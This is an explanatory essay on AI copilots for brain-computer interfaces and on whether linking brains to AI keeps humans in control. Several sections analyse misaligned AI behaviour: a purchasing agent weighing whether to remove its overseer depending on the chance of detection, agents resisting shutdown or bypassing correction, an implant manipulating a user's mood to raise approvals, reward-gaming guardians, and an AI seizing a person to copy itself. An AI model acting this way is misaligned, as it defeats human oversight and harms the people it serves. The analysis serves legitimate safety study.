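The arm copilot used a camera and an object-recognition program to find coloured blocks on a table and the crosses where they belonged. The person steered the arm, and the copilot picked up a block when the arm came within 2.54 cm of it and put it down when the arm came close to a cross. The copilot did not mix its own commands with the person's or guess which block the person wanted. Without the copilot, the person had to hover near one spot for four seconds to trigger a grasp, so part of the copilot's advantage came from an easier trigger.

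In the first arm task, participants had to move one particular block to one particular cross. The supplement to the published article, *Brain–computer interface control with artificial intelligence copilots*, gives the number of successes:

| Participant | Without the copilot | With the copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Paralysed man | 0 of 32 | 10 of 32 |
| First participant without a disability | 10 of 32 | 25 of 32 |
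| Second | 3 of 16 | 8 of 16 |
| Third | 12 of 32 | 30 of 32 |

In a second task, the paralysed man had to move four blocks in a set order. By the end of each attempt, he had put an average of 93% of the blocks on the right crosses. He did much better than in the single-block task, where picking up the wrong block counted as a failure, because he could now correct his mistakes. UCLA Samueli's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025) reports that moving four blocks took him about six and a half minutes and that he could not do the task without AI. The figures for unaided attempts come from the single-block task, but he failed that 32 times, so it is very unlikely that he could have moved four blocks unaided.

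These are large improvements, but only one of the four participants was paralysed, and the researchers had chosen people whose EEG suited the decoder. They tested two more people with paralysed legs for a day each but stopped because the decoder could not reliably detect their attempts to move. Lee and colleagues also warn that people with ALS may not produce strong enough signals.

The participants stood in for people who cannot use their hands, but none of them needed a brain link to move a cursor. Three moved their hands to produce the signals, and the other participant was a man paralysed from the waist down, a condition that normally leaves people able to use a mouse.

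### Acting only when every goal agrees

A copilot that always contributes can hinder the user, particularly when it has inferred the wrong goal. *Shared Autonomy with IDA* (McMahan, Peng and colleagues, 2024) tested a copilot that replaces the person's command only when its own would be better for every goal the person might have. Some UCLA researchers worked on both studies, but this one used game controllers and no brain signals.

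IDA stands for interventional diffusion assistance. ("Diffusion" refers to how the copilot generates its actions.) The researchers first trained an expert program on the task. For any action and any goal, the expert can estimate the total reward that would follow if it took over afterwards. IDA uses these estimates to compare the person's action with the copilot's for each possible goal:

*A* = (goals for which the copilot's action is better − goals for which the person's is better) / number of goals

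The copilot acts only if *A* = 1. Suppose a player is landing a spacecraft at one of three sites, and the expert scores the possible actions like this:

| Situation | Action | Left site | Middle site | Right site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flying normally | Person steers left | 80 | 30 | 5 |
| | Copilot would steer right | 10 | 40 | 75 |
| Tipping over | Person fires the main engine | −90 | −90 | −90 |
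| | Copilot would level the craft | 60 | 70 | 60 |

In normal flight, the copilot's action is better for two of the three sites, so *A* = (2 − 1)/3, or about 0.33. The person keeps control because she may be heading for the left site. When the craft is tipping over, levelling it is better wherever she wants to land, so *A* = 1 and the copilot takes over.

McMahan and colleagues proved a lower bound on how well this works for two extreme kinds of player. If the player's actions are nearly perfect, the combined system's expected reward is at least what the player would earn alone, and if they are about as bad as possible, it is at least what the copilot would earn. Most people fall between these extremes. The expert's estimates also assume that an expert takes all the later actions, but the person keeps playing.

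Eight people then used joysticks to play a spacecraft-landing game, without being told which kind of help they had. The constant copilot in this comparison altered every command to make it more like an expert's, instead of using a weighted mix.

| | Landed at the goal | Crashed | Ran out of time | Landed elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 14.0% | 85.8% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| Constant copilot | 68.2% | 3.6% | 13.8% | 14.4% |
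| IDA | 91.7% | 8.2% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

The constant copilot prevented the most crashes, but about one flight in seven ended with a safe landing in the wrong place. With IDA, slightly more flights crashed, but people almost always landed where they meant to.

IDA's rule would probably have done little in the UCLA cursor task. On an empty screen, every direction is right for some target, so the copilot's command would almost never be better than the user's for all targets. The rule prevents actions that would be bad for any goal, but it cannot help the user reach a particular target because it does not infer which one the user wants.

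### Helping more when the goal is clearer

A more recent system, BRACE, estimates the probability of each possible goal and uses those estimates to set the AI's weight. In *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms*, Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues (2026) describe the system and prove, under certain assumptions, that the AI should help less when the goal is uncertain and more when obstacles leave little room for error.

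To see how such an estimate works, suppose there are four equally likely targets: left, right, up and down. A decoder reads the intended direction correctly 70% of the time and gives each of the other three 10% of the time. If it reads "left, left, up", the evidence for each target is:

- left: 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.049
- up: 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.007
- right and down: 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001 each

The left target therefore has a probability of 0.049/0.058, or about 84%, even though one of the three readings contradicted it. BRACE could now give the AI more weight than at the start.

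Farhadi and colleagues compared BRACE with IDA and an older method in tests that included people steering a cursor. They report that BRACE had a 6.3% higher success rate and 41% more efficient paths than the earlier methods. BRACE takes movement commands as input, and an EEG decoder could in principle supply them.

### Who is responsible for the movement

Choosing one of eight targets takes three bits of information. The AI copilot can supply everything else, including the path, the speed and the moment to stop. As copilots improve, people will hit more targets but control less of each movement themselves.

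This need not matter to someone who wants a drink. If she chooses the cup and the arm fetches it, she may be glad not to have steered every centimetre. She loses more when the AI also predicts her choice. In the UCLA experiment, the AI could not predict the targets in advance because they came up at random. But Lee and colleagues imagine a copilot that detects a cup on the table, infers from how people usually use cups that the user wants to drink, and needs only a command like "move forward" to do the rest.

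Suppose such a copilot has learned that she wants the cup 97% of the time and each of three other objects 1% of the time. The cup is straight ahead, and today she wants the book on the left. With the same decoder as before, each "left" reading makes the book seven times as likely relative to the cup. The odds start at 97 to 1 in favour of the cup, then fall to about 14 to 1 after one reading and 2 to 1 after two. The book becomes the more likely goal only after the third reading, and by then the arm may already have reached the cup.

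This copilot could fetch the right object 97% of the time without reading her brain, so a high success rate doesn't show that she was in control. A better test would count how often she gets what she wants when her choice is unusual.

### What users say about their control

After each round of the landing game, players rated from 1 to 5 how much they thought their inputs had affected the spacecraft's path. They rated IDA about the same as flying alone, even though it sometimes replaced their commands, and significantly higher than the constant copilot. They also felt more in control with IDA than with the constant copilot and found the game easier.

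A highly autonomous system can do better than direct control by brain signals, but *Semi-Autonomous Robotic Arm Reaching With Hybrid Gaze–Brain Machine Interface* cites evidence that users preferred to have more control. In *Levels of shared autonomy in brain-robot interfaces*, Douglas, Di Vincenzo and colleagues (2026) likewise criticise highly automated systems for reducing people's sense of empowerment. Their own system, for robots in a shared kitchen, combines EEG with muscle signals and eye tracking and offers three levels of automation. The editorial *Brain-Computer Interfaces (BCIs) for daily activities* reports from this work that more automation can make the task much less tiring without reducing accuracy. A user might reasonably choose a high level when tired and a low one when she wants to cook for herself.

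Feeling in control is important for the user, but it is poor evidence that she is in control. Farhadi and colleagues write in their review that help based on a correct guess can feel like an extension of the user's own will, while wrong guesses lead to frustrating conflicts. If so, people will mainly notice the copilot when it gets their goal wrong. A copilot that predicted a user almost perfectly could take over nearly all of her movements without her feeling any loss of control.

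### Goals that the designers already know

In all these systems, the designers built the AI to serve the person's goal. The UCLA cursor copilot earned its reward by moving the cursor closer to the simulated user's target. When it steered against a person, it had misjudged her goal, and a better copilot would do so less often. An agent with its own goals might keep steering against her even when it understood what she wanted, and could have reasons to resist her control.

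Researchers could study a mild version of this problem by rewarding a cursor copilot for reaching a different target from the person's. They could then measure how often she still reached her own target at each weight, and how much effort it took.

The possible goals were also few, and the designers usually knew them in advance. The cursor copilot and the landing game each had nine. IDA protects only the goals on its list, so if a pilot saw people on the ground and wanted to crash the spacecraft somewhere harmless, the copilot would override her, because crashing is bad for every landing site on the list. McMahan and colleagues also tested IDA on a simulated arm without a list of possible goals, using random nearby positions as the goals instead. It still helped a clumsy simulated user, but those goals were all places to move the arm to.

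Nobody could write such a list for the hospital's purchasing agent, because the manager might want low prices, reliable deliveries, good relations with a local firm, or something she has not thought of yet. Most of her decisions also can't be blended with the agent's. A cursor can move 70% her way and 30% the agent's, but the hospital either signs a contract or doesn't, so when she and the agent disagree, one has to overrule the other.

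## An AI agent whose connected human can overrule it

Suppose the hospital lets the purchasing manager overrule the agent. She wears an EEG cap while the agent works, and whenever a decoder detects that she objects to an order, the agent has to drop it or let her choose another. Unlike the cursor copilots, the purchasing agent might have learned a goal of its own in training, such as spending as little as possible, and her objections would then interfere with that goal.

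### The incentive to remove the human

niplav expects such an agent to try to end the arrangement. The argument has four steps:

1. The agent is a maximizer, so it picks whatever it expects to score highest on its goal.
2. Its goal differs from the manager's. It wants low spending, while she also wants the gloves to arrive on time.
3. Each time she replaces a cheap order with a dependable one, the agent's score falls.
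4. The agent therefore expects a higher score if she can't overrule it, which gives it a reason to take that power away.

This can happen even if the agent has no ill will towards her. If its orders would save $100,000 a year and her changes reduce that to $80,000, her power to overrule it costs the agent $20,000 a year in savings.

Whether the agent acts on this incentive depends on the risk of being caught. Suppose the hospital would notice any interference 30% of the time and shut the agent down, leaving it with no savings. Interfering would then be worth 0.7 × 100,000 = $70,000, so the agent does better by not interfering. If the hospital would notice only 10% of the time, interfering is worth $90,000 and becomes the better choice. Good security can keep the human in place for a while, but a more capable agent would probably be harder to catch.

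niplav concludes that merging can help only if the AI is already aligned or isn't a maximizer. This is a serious problem for Musk's and Altman's proposals. The brain link doesn't change the argument either way, since a manager with a cancel button would give the agent the same incentive.

Clark's preprint *The Veto Variable* (2026) discusses an objection from the philosopher Gallow, who found that an agent with randomly chosen desires would be only somewhat biased towards keeping its options open, and not reliably inclined to protect its own survival. Clark replies that being stopped early makes any goal that takes time harder to reach, whatever goals are typical. He concedes that this shows the direction of the incentive but not its size, and that nobody knows whether today's leading models represent shutdown as a loss.

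### An AI that is aligned, or is not a maximizer

An agent that wants exactly what the manager wants has no reason to remove her. But Clark argues that good intentions towards people aren't enough, which narrows niplav's exception for aligned AI. Suppose the agent wants the greatest total welfare for the hospital's 1,000 patients and staff, and is sure it knows how to achieve this. It would not want to harm them, but if it thinks the manager's objections make the hospital slightly worse, it still has a reason to reduce their effect, and any harm this does to her counts for only one person in a thousand.

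On Clark's assumptions, that harm would deter the agent only if bypassing her improved total welfare by less than about 0.1%. One of those assumptions is that the agent sees no value in being corrected. So an AI "already aligned" in niplav's sense would have to wish people well and also either care about them keeping control or recognise that it might be wrong.

The other exception is an AI that doesn't maximize, though niplav says that describing such an AI exactly is an open problem. One candidate is an agent with incomplete preferences. For example, someone may have no preference between a concert and a good dinner, and still have none if the dinner comes with a free drink. If the purchasing agent's preferences about being overruled were like this, it would have no reason to make even a small sacrifice to avoid it. Clark says the philosopher Thornley's proposal for solving the shutdown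 problem deliberately creates incomplete preferences, and he accepts that his own argument doesn't apply to such agents.

It is hard to build an agent like this that still buys gloves competently. *The shutdown problem* (2024) presents three theorems which suggest that agents meeting some innocent-looking conditions will often try to prevent people from pressing a shutdown button, or try to get them to press it, even when the agents lose something by doing so. Rewarding the agent for being overruled could therefore backfire, because it might propose bad orders to collect the reward.

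### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes an AI whose goal is to satisfy a human's preferences, but which has incomplete information about them. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human decide. If she understands her own interests, she will stop the action only when it is bad for her, so letting her decide helps the AI achieve its goal.

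Suppose the purchasing agent is considering a two-year contract with a new supplier. It estimates a 60% chance that the contract would be worth +10 to the manager and a 40% chance that it would be worth −20. The table also shows how an agent that is 99% sure the contract is good would value the same options.

| Option | Calculation when 60% sure | Value when 60% sure | Value when 99% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
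| Sign without asking | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) | −2 | 9.7 |
| Do nothing | | 0 | 0 |
| Ask the manager, with no errors | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 | 6 | 9.9 |
| Ask through a decoder that errs 20% of the time | 0.6 × 0.8 × 10 + 0.4 × 0.2 × (−20) | 3.2 | 7.9 |

When the agent is 60% sure, asking the human is the best choice, even through the unreliable decoder. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that, with a perfectly rational human, asking is never worse than the alternatives and is strictly better whenever the agent thinks the action could be good or bad.

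The agent has a reason to ask her because her decision is connected to what is good for her. If a coin toss decided instead, asking would be worth half of −2, which is −1, and the agent would do better to do nothing. An agent that treats her objections as random interference, like lightning striking its power supply, has no reason to preserve her ability to object.

In the game, the human can only approve or refuse an action, but niplav's connected human can also replace it. If the manager could swap a bad contract for one worth 5, asking her would be worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5 = 8 instead of 6. So an agent that shares her goals has more reason to keep a human who can make changes, while an agent with different goals has more reason to remove her.

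### How decoder errors weaken the reason to defer

When the agent is 99% sure that a contract is good, signing it is worth 9.7 and asking through the decoder is worth only about 7.9, so the agent bypasses the manager. Out of 1,000 such contracts, 990 would be good and 10 bad. The decoder would report an objection to 198 of the good ones and 8 of the bad ones, so an agent that obeyed every objection would lose 198 good contracts to avoid 8 bad ones.

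In general, let *p* be the probability that the contract is good and *e* the decoder's error rate. Compared with signing at once, asking loses 10 when the decoder wrongly blocks a good contract and saves 20 when it correctly blocks a bad one. Asking is therefore better than signing if:

20 × (1 − *p*)(1 − *e*) > 10 × *pe*

The table shows how sure the agent has to be before it stops asking. If it thinks the contract is probably bad, it also stops asking and does nothing.

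| Decoder's error rate | Does nothing if less sure than | Signs without asking if more sure than |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 99.5% |
| 5% | 10% | 97% |
| 20% | 33% | 89% |
| 30% | 46% | 82% |
| 50% | 67% | 67% |

The EEG decoder in the image-generator experiment erred about 19% of the time. If a button errs 1% of the time, replacing it with such a decoder would lower the confidence level at which the agent stops asking from 99.5% to about 89%. The agent that is 99% sure would then act without asking through the decoder, but it would still ask a manager with a button, because asking through the button is worth 9.8. Taking the majority of three independent decoder readings would raise the level to about 95%.

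*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) makes a similar point about noisy channels that turn "yes" into "no". In its example, a digital assistant thinks a hotel booking is worth somewhere between −10 and 90 to its user Alice, with every value in between equally likely. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average, and asking her is worth 40.5 if the assistant always hears her correctly. An error rate of about 1.2% would eliminate that advantage.

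Neth also doubts that an AI will always value information about what people want. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst outcome may avoid evidence that could mislead it. An agent that isn't certain it will interpret new evidence correctly can sometimes expect to do better without it.

The person can also be wrong. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of an autonomous car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't give the child an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) works out the AI's best choice for any belief it holds and any kind of human error. An adult's brain signal recorded in the first second may be less reliable than a decision she had considered for an hour, so the agent would have good reason to give it less weight.

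An agent that bypasses the manager may be serving her well. If its 99% confidence is justified, signing gives her a better result on average than asking through the decoder. But if its confidence is misplaced and the true probability is 60%, signing gives her −2 on average, while asking through the decoder would have given her 3.2.

### Better data about values, less reason to ask

A commenter on Long's 2021 post about brain data noted that an AI of this kind stops accepting correction once it can predict the person accurately. This is a problem for anyone who wants to use brain recordings both to teach an AI people's values and to keep it obedient, because the better the AI predicts the manager, the less it learns by asking her. Even with no errors, asking is worth only 0.2 more than signing when the agent is 99% sure, so the agent would skip the question if her time were worth more than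 that.

Writers on AI safety call this the problem of fully updated deference. A comment on *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* explains why it matters even for an AI that tries to learn what people want. If the AI has learned a person's preferences perfectly, it may be harmless if she can no longer correct it. But if it is convinced that she loves vanilla ice cream, her request for chocolate won't change its mind, because it may decide that she is hiding her real taste.

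Brain recordings could easily produce this kind of false certainty. Suppose the agent starts 60% sure that the manager would want the contract, and a decoder that is right 80% of the time detects a favourable reaction to each of three drafts. If the agent treats the readings as independent, each one multiplies the odds by 4:

- The odds start at 1.5 to 1.
- After three readings they are 1.5 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 96 to 1, or about 99%.

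But perhaps she liked the layout, which was the same in all three drafts. The three readings would then be worth no more than one, leaving the odds at 6 to 1, or about 86%. At those odds the agent would still ask, but it would sign if it mistakenly treated the readings as independent.

Uncertainty doesn't help either if it is about the wrong question. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates this with an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour and is unsure only about the colour. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) studies games between a human and an AI that has a 10% chance of a programming mistake reversing the sign of its reward. The AI doesn't know that such a mistake is possible, so it doesn't treat the human's objection as evidence of one. In some of the games, the human could expect to lose whatever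 she did.

Brain data could also weaken the AI's deference by giving it another way to find out what the person wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that their result assumes her decision is the AI's only source of information about the goal. If the AI has another source, such as a cap that records her reactions all day, it may have a reason to bypass her, learn from that source, and then decide for itself.

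### Which direction the information flows

The off-switch game also assumes that the human knows everything the AI knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption but still assumes that the human and the AI want the same outcome. In one example, an AI helps a person delete files. She knows which version of the operating system she has, and the AI knows whether the program it would run was written for the old version or the new one. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the program is worth 0.

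| | Program for the old version | Program for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| She has the old version | +3 | −5 |
| She has the new version | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks, she can't tell which program it has. She does best by agreeing only if she has the new version, which gives (−1 + 5)/4 = 1 on average. She and the AI do better if it runs the old program without asking and asks only about the new one. She still agrees only if she has the new version, and the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. So even an AI that shares a rational person's goals may do better by sometimes acting without asking her.

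Garber and colleagues show that if the human can tell the AI everything she knows, there is a best joint strategy in which the AI never has to ask her. If the AI can tell her everything it knows, there is a best joint strategy in which it always asks her.

This complicates Musk's plan to speed up the flow of information out of the brain. In this model, a perfect link from the human to the AI would let the AI make every decision with no loss to either side, so it would no longer need her approval. To keep her in charge, designers would want information to flow from the AI to her, and a clear explanation on a screen might help more with that than a recording implant. But Garber and colleagues also found cases where letting the AI send more messages made it ask her less often.

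### Ranking deference above the task

Designers could try to keep the AI unsure of itself, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that this makes it less useful. If the purchasing agent should be 99% sure but its designers keep its confidence at 60%, it asks the human through the decoder and earns 7.9 per contract instead of 9.7.

In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) instead rewards deference directly. The agent has five separate goals, in order of importance: waiting for approval, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing its task. Their weights are far enough apart that success at the task can never make up for failing to wait.

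Suppose the agent earns 100 points for waiting and loses 100 for acting without approval. If both choices satisfy the other safety goals equally, the agent that is 99% sure now scores 107.9 for asking through the decoder and −90.3 for signing. It asks even though it expects to lose a good contract one time in five. Better brain data wouldn't undermine this result, because it doesn't depend on the AI being unsure. Nayebi shows that it also holds when the human makes mistakes.

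But an agent that always defers can still do harm. To guarantee that the human benefits, Nayebi has to assume that the human stops the agent whenever she should expect its action to leave her worse off. A faulty decoder breaks this assumption because some of her objections never reach the agent. If a contract has only a 20% chance of being good, asking through the decoder is worth 0.2 × 0.8 × 10 + 0.8 × 0.2 × (−20) = −1.6. Doing nothing would be worth 0, but the agent asks anyway because its designers gave waiting priority over the result.

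The method also depends on training the five goals into the agent accurately. Nayebi proves that small errors in learning them create a limited risk of failure, though the risk adds up over many steps. If someone later alters the agent, no general procedure can determine whether it will ever misbehave, although its behavior can be checked over a limited number of steps.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues for combining several of these ideas. With "non-Archimedean" utilities, no amount of a less important good can outweigh a more important one. Nayebi's weights are meant to put obedience above the task in this way. None of these designs requires a brain-computer interface.

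## Interfaces that also write to the brain

The purchasing manager and the hospital's agent remain separate, however much power the manager has to overrule it. Musk wants the AI to become part of the person, which requires write access, the ability to change brain activity.

### "The AI would be me"

The fullest account of Musk's idea is *Neuralink and the Brain's Magical Future*, which Tim Urban wrote for Wait But Why in 2017 after interviewing Musk. Musk imagined linking each brain to a personal AI system in the cloud, which would join the limbic system and the cortex as a third layer of the mind. Just as people say "I'm hungry" rather than "My limbic system is hungry", someone whose AI solved a problem would think that she had solved it. If she and the AI disagreed about a plan, it would feel like arguing with herself.

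One night this idea made sense to Urban, and he concluded, "The AI would be me." The next day he tried to explain it to a friend and confused them both. He has since gone back and forth between that idea and the more familiar one of an AI that talks to him inside his head.

Musk told Urban that the more separate an AI is from people, the more likely it is to turn on them, which is why he wants a fast link between the two. As niplav objected, the limbic system is a poor model for an AI more intelligent than people. Hunger can distract someone from her work, but such an AI could also devise a plan to get around her objections.

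The feeling that a thought is one's own also doesn't show whose goals the thought serves. Suppose the manager has such a link to an agent whose only goal is low spending, and "we should drop the dependable supplier" feels like her own idea. She would probably check it less carefully than she would check the same advice from a salesman. If the link worked as Urban describes, she would lose one of her reasons to be suspicious.

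### What stimulation can do so far

Doctors already use devices that write to the nervous system. In a paper on the dangers of BCIs, Rafferty (2021) lists cochlear implants for hearing, retinal implants for sight, and deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease and chronic pain. He also cites experiments in which stimulation improved memory.

Older deep brain stimulators deliver a preset current, which can cause unwanted movements and changes in mood. *Superintelligence Superintimate* describes a newer, adaptive kind that typically measures electrical rhythms of 13 to 30 cycles per second in the subthalamic nucleus, a small structure deep in the brain that helps control movement. When these rhythms strengthen, which can happen before a tremor, the device adjusts the stimulation within 10 milliseconds.

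Suppose such a device sets its voltage to one of 16 levels 100 times a second. Each setting carries 4 bits, so the device sends 400 bits per second into the brain, about ten times the estimated rate of speech. The patient still receives no message, because the current affects a great many neurons at once and the device can only turn it up or down.

A cochlear implant conveys detailed information. The ones Urban described had 16 electrodes, and sound engineering created the effect of seven more in each of the 15 gaps between them, for an effective total of 121. This works because each place along the inner ear responds to a particular pitch, so engineers know roughly what each electrode will sound like.

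Nobody has a similar map for the thought that the cheap supplier will be late. If Bostrom is right that each brain stores complex ideas in its own way, engineers would need to work out a new map for each user. An implant could play the manager a spoken sentence about the supplier, but she would judge it like any other remark.

Mood is easier to influence. *Superintelligence Superintimate* says that adaptive stimulation for depression already adjusts circuits associated with mood in real time, and that there is no practical obstacle to going from this to "nudging" people. The second claim seems too strong if nudging means steering someone towards a particular supplier, but a general change in mood could still affect many of their decisions.

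### Changing the person who is supposed to judge

When a person guides an AI, her reactions are evidence of what she wants, and an AI that can write to her brain could tamper with that evidence. Suppose an agent makes purchases for a manager, and its reward is a decoder's estimate of her satisfaction. The agent could raise that estimate either by buying well or by stimulating her brain. An agent whose goals differ from the manager's already has a reason to remove her, because she can overrule it. With write access, it could instead change her brain activity so that she no longer objects.

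This could happen without any plan to deceive her. Suppose the manager has an implant for a tremor. Two settings control the tremor equally well, but one also makes her slightly more cheerful. The designers reward the implant's software for smooth cooperation between her and the purchasing agent, which they measure by how often she approves the agent's proposals. Among equally good proposals, she approves 65 out of 100 with the setting that makes her more cheerful and 50 with the other, so the software would learn to use the first.

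Bhattacharjee, Pilkington and Farahany (2025) warn of this kind of failure in their paper on fiduciary AI. A system optimized for speed or engagement might learn to influence its user's moods or choices, and she might invent her own explanation for the change.

The AI could change the manager's values, so she no longer minds late deliveries. It could affect her judgement, so she still minds but feels sure the gloves will arrive on time. Or it could make her so trusting that she agrees to give it more access to her brain. This last change would be especially serious because her consent is supposed to protect her from the other two.

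The hospital could ask for her consent while the stimulation is off, which would remove any temporary effect on her mood. But brains adapt to tools people use regularly, as Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out, so some changes might remain. And with her tremor back, she might agree to almost anything that would get the implant switched on again.

niplav considers a more extreme case, in which an unaligned AI takes control of a person and uses her to start copies of itself on more powerful computers. Designers could restrict the AI to a few bits and specific brain regions, but that would make the connection less useful. niplav also doubts that the restriction would be safe, because the brain is not modular. Moreover, people evolved among others who tried to manipulate them with words, but never faced an opponent that could act directly on their neurons.

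A device that adjusts one current to treat a tremor could not make its user rent a server. niplav's warning applies instead to the fast two-way link that Musk wants, which nobody has built.

### What an AI can do with read-only access

If the interface can only record, the AI can't take control of the brain directly, though niplav notes that it could learn about human psychology faster. It could still change the manager's brain activity indirectly by persuading her through a screen, for example by rewording a proposal until the signals from her EEG cap improved.

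But persuasion is easier to guard against than stimulation. The manager can stop reading, and she has spent her life learning to doubt what people tell her. Her colleagues can also read the proposals and tell her if they think the agent is flattering her, but they would learn much less from a log of voltages.

Some devices blur the distinction between reading and writing. Bhattacharjee and colleagues mention two sleep headbands that monitor EEG and play sounds to alter brain activity. A law that banned only stimulating electrodes would not cover them.

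Recording can affect thinking too. *Superintelligence Superintimate* reports Farahany's argument that people who know others can observe their thoughts will censor the thoughts themselves. If the manager's employer could see from her cap whenever she doubted an order, she might learn to stop doubting orders.

### Duties of loyalty and care

Bhattacharjee and colleagues propose treating brain-connected AI as a fiduciary. A fiduciary is someone, such as a doctor or lawyer, whom the law requires to act in another person's interests. They want developers to build three duties into the AI:

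- *Loyalty*: It must not put profit or third parties ahead of the user, and must disclose conflicts of interest.
- *Care*: Developers must test and monitor it thoroughly, and it must support the user's ability to make informed decisions.
- *Confidentiality*: It must reveal as little brain data as possible and share it only with the user's informed consent.

In this design, one model decodes the brain signals and proposes actions. A second, the "guardian", checks each action against fiduciary duties and can block it. Experts such as doctors and ethicists would train the guardian by rating its decisions, and it could also learn by observing how human fiduciaries behave.

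For example, a paralysed person's brain begins preparing to reach for a cup before she is aware of deciding to. The guardian would let a robot arm use this early activity to be more responsive, but would not let the arm move until she consciously intended it to. The system would also regularly compare its reading of the early signals with what she then chose to do, and recalibrate if they differed.

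Inspectors could check compliance with some of these duties. For confidentiality, they could test whether raw recordings leave the device. Bhattacharjee and colleagues think mathematical proofs could guarantee that some rules of this kind are followed. For loyalty, inspectors could read a company's contracts to see whether advertisers pay it to influence users.

Verifying that the AI serves the user's interests is much harder. The guardian has to learn those interests partly from human ratings, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues acknowledge that a model may learn to game such feedback. If that happened, a second guardian would be needed to check the first.

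Write access also undermines the comparison between the AI's proposal and the user's conscious intentions. If stimulation has made the manager want a cheap contract, her intention matches the proposal and the guardian detects no problem. It could compare her with how she was before the implant, but a difference wouldn't prove that stimulation caused the change, because people also change their minds for good reasons.

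An inspector could instead switch between the implant's two settings at random and count her approvals. After 200 proposals, a difference between 50% and 65% would be about twice its standard error, so the inspector would probably notice it. But if the second setting raised approvals only from 50% to 52%, detecting the difference by the same standard would take about 5,000 proposals at each setting, or 250 working days at 40 proposals a day. Over those 10,000 proposals, an agent that used the second setting throughout would gain about 200 extra approvals.

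*Superintelligence Superintimate* suggests limiting a learning stimulator to voltages, frequencies and pulse widths that a regulator has approved, with a clinical review whenever it goes outside them. This limit is easy to check and should prevent many injuries, but it would not stop the mood effect in the example, because both settings could be within the approved range.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues call technical protections "necessary but insufficient" and also want independent ethics committees, continuous monitoring and laws that make companies liable for breaches. Legal duties could help even when nobody can prove what a model was doing, since a court can punish a company for a conflict of interest. But a lawsuit deters only the company, which may be unable to make the AI comply if the AI's goals differ from the company's too.

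### A model of authentic consent

In *Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids*, Kenta Kitamura models how much a person could add to her brain to keep up with AI and still give authentic consent. The model compares adding machines, organoids (lab-grown brain tissue) or both. Each option adds to the natural brain's processing capacity, Φ_H.

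| Option | Total processing capacity | Risk to identity | Capacity for authentic consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural brain | Φ_H | None | Limited |
| Brain and machine | No limit | None | Limited |
| Brain and organoid | No limit | Grows with the organoid | No limit |
| Brain, machine and organoid | No limit | Lower than with an organoid alone | No limit |

The limit on consent follows from an assumption that any processing that directly determines whether consent is valid must happen in the user's own brain. A machine can help, but the brain has to handle whatever information passes between them. The capacity for consent is therefore

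*g*(Φ_H, *I*), with *I* ≤ Φ_H

where *I* is the flow of information and *g* increases with both quantities. The highest possible value is *g*(Φ_H, Φ_H), however powerful the machine. Kitamura assumes that AI grows exponentially, so at some point a brain with only a machine falls behind. Organoids raise the limit because the model counts them as part of the brain.

In this model, the compromise of combining machines with organoids mostly delays the need for more lab-grown tissue. Suppose a natural brain has a capacity of 1, a person can authentically direct a machine with four times her brain's capacity, and AI doubles every year. To match AI when it reaches 40, she needs a machine of 32 and a brain of 8, of which 7 is lab-grown. A year later she needs a brain of 16. With organoids alone, she would have needed a brain of 40 and then 80. Adding the machine delays the need for any given brain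 size by about 2.3 years, but the amount of lab-grown tissue keeps increasing, and the risk to her identity increases with it.

The model contains no measurements, so it can't predict when these limits would arrive. It also assigns machines zero identity risk, because its risk formula depends only on the size of the organoid.

When an interface can write to the brain, the model's main weakness is that consent counts as authentic under it because of where the processing happens. If an implant has made the manager more trusting, she may do all the thinking about her consent in her own brain and still reach the answer that the implant produced.

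### Whether the merged person would still be the same person

In *The Future of the Mind*, Susan Schneider considers someone who adds a chip to improve her memory, adds another years later to connect to the internet, and keeps going. Schneider asks, "At what point will you even be you?" She argues that if the changes are drastic enough, the improved person may be somebody else.

The opinion piece *Should You Merge With A.I.?* bases the argument on "essential properties", the things that make someone who she is. Greater intelligence or a longer life benefits her only if she is still there to enjoy it. If she loses an essential property, she ceases to exist, even if someone with her name and memories goes on living. But philosophers disagree about which properties are essential, so she can't be sure which enhancements are safe. Nautilus' *You Won't Survive a Merger with AI* concludes that people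 who enhance themselves might end their lives without knowing it. According to Futurism, Schneider said in the *Financial Times* that Musk's project could amount to "suicide for the human mind".

One reply is that people survive great changes if they happen gradually. A woman of 60 may share few opinions or memories with the girl she was at ten, but we don't usually think the girl died. If an implant changed her at a similar pace, she might survive that too.

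But a slow process can still leave very little of the original. Sotala and Yampolskiy's 2015 survey reports de Garis's argument that computers could be so much more powerful than brains that a hybrid would hardly differ from a pure AI. If the machine part starts with the same capacity as the brain and doubles every year, the brain provides about 0.1% of the total after ten years. That small part might still set the goals. Sotala and Yampolskiy think that the outcome depends on the design and that connecting brains to very unfamiliar kinds of programs could give people "cyborg values".

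On the extended-mind view, by contrast, a tool someone constantly relies on, such as a notebook that serves as her memory, can be part of her mind. Urban similarly says, in a line quoted on organism.earth's *Tim Urban* page, that a person's capabilities make them a cyborg, whichever side of the skull those capabilities come from. On this view, people have been adding to themselves for centuries, and an implant would be another addition.

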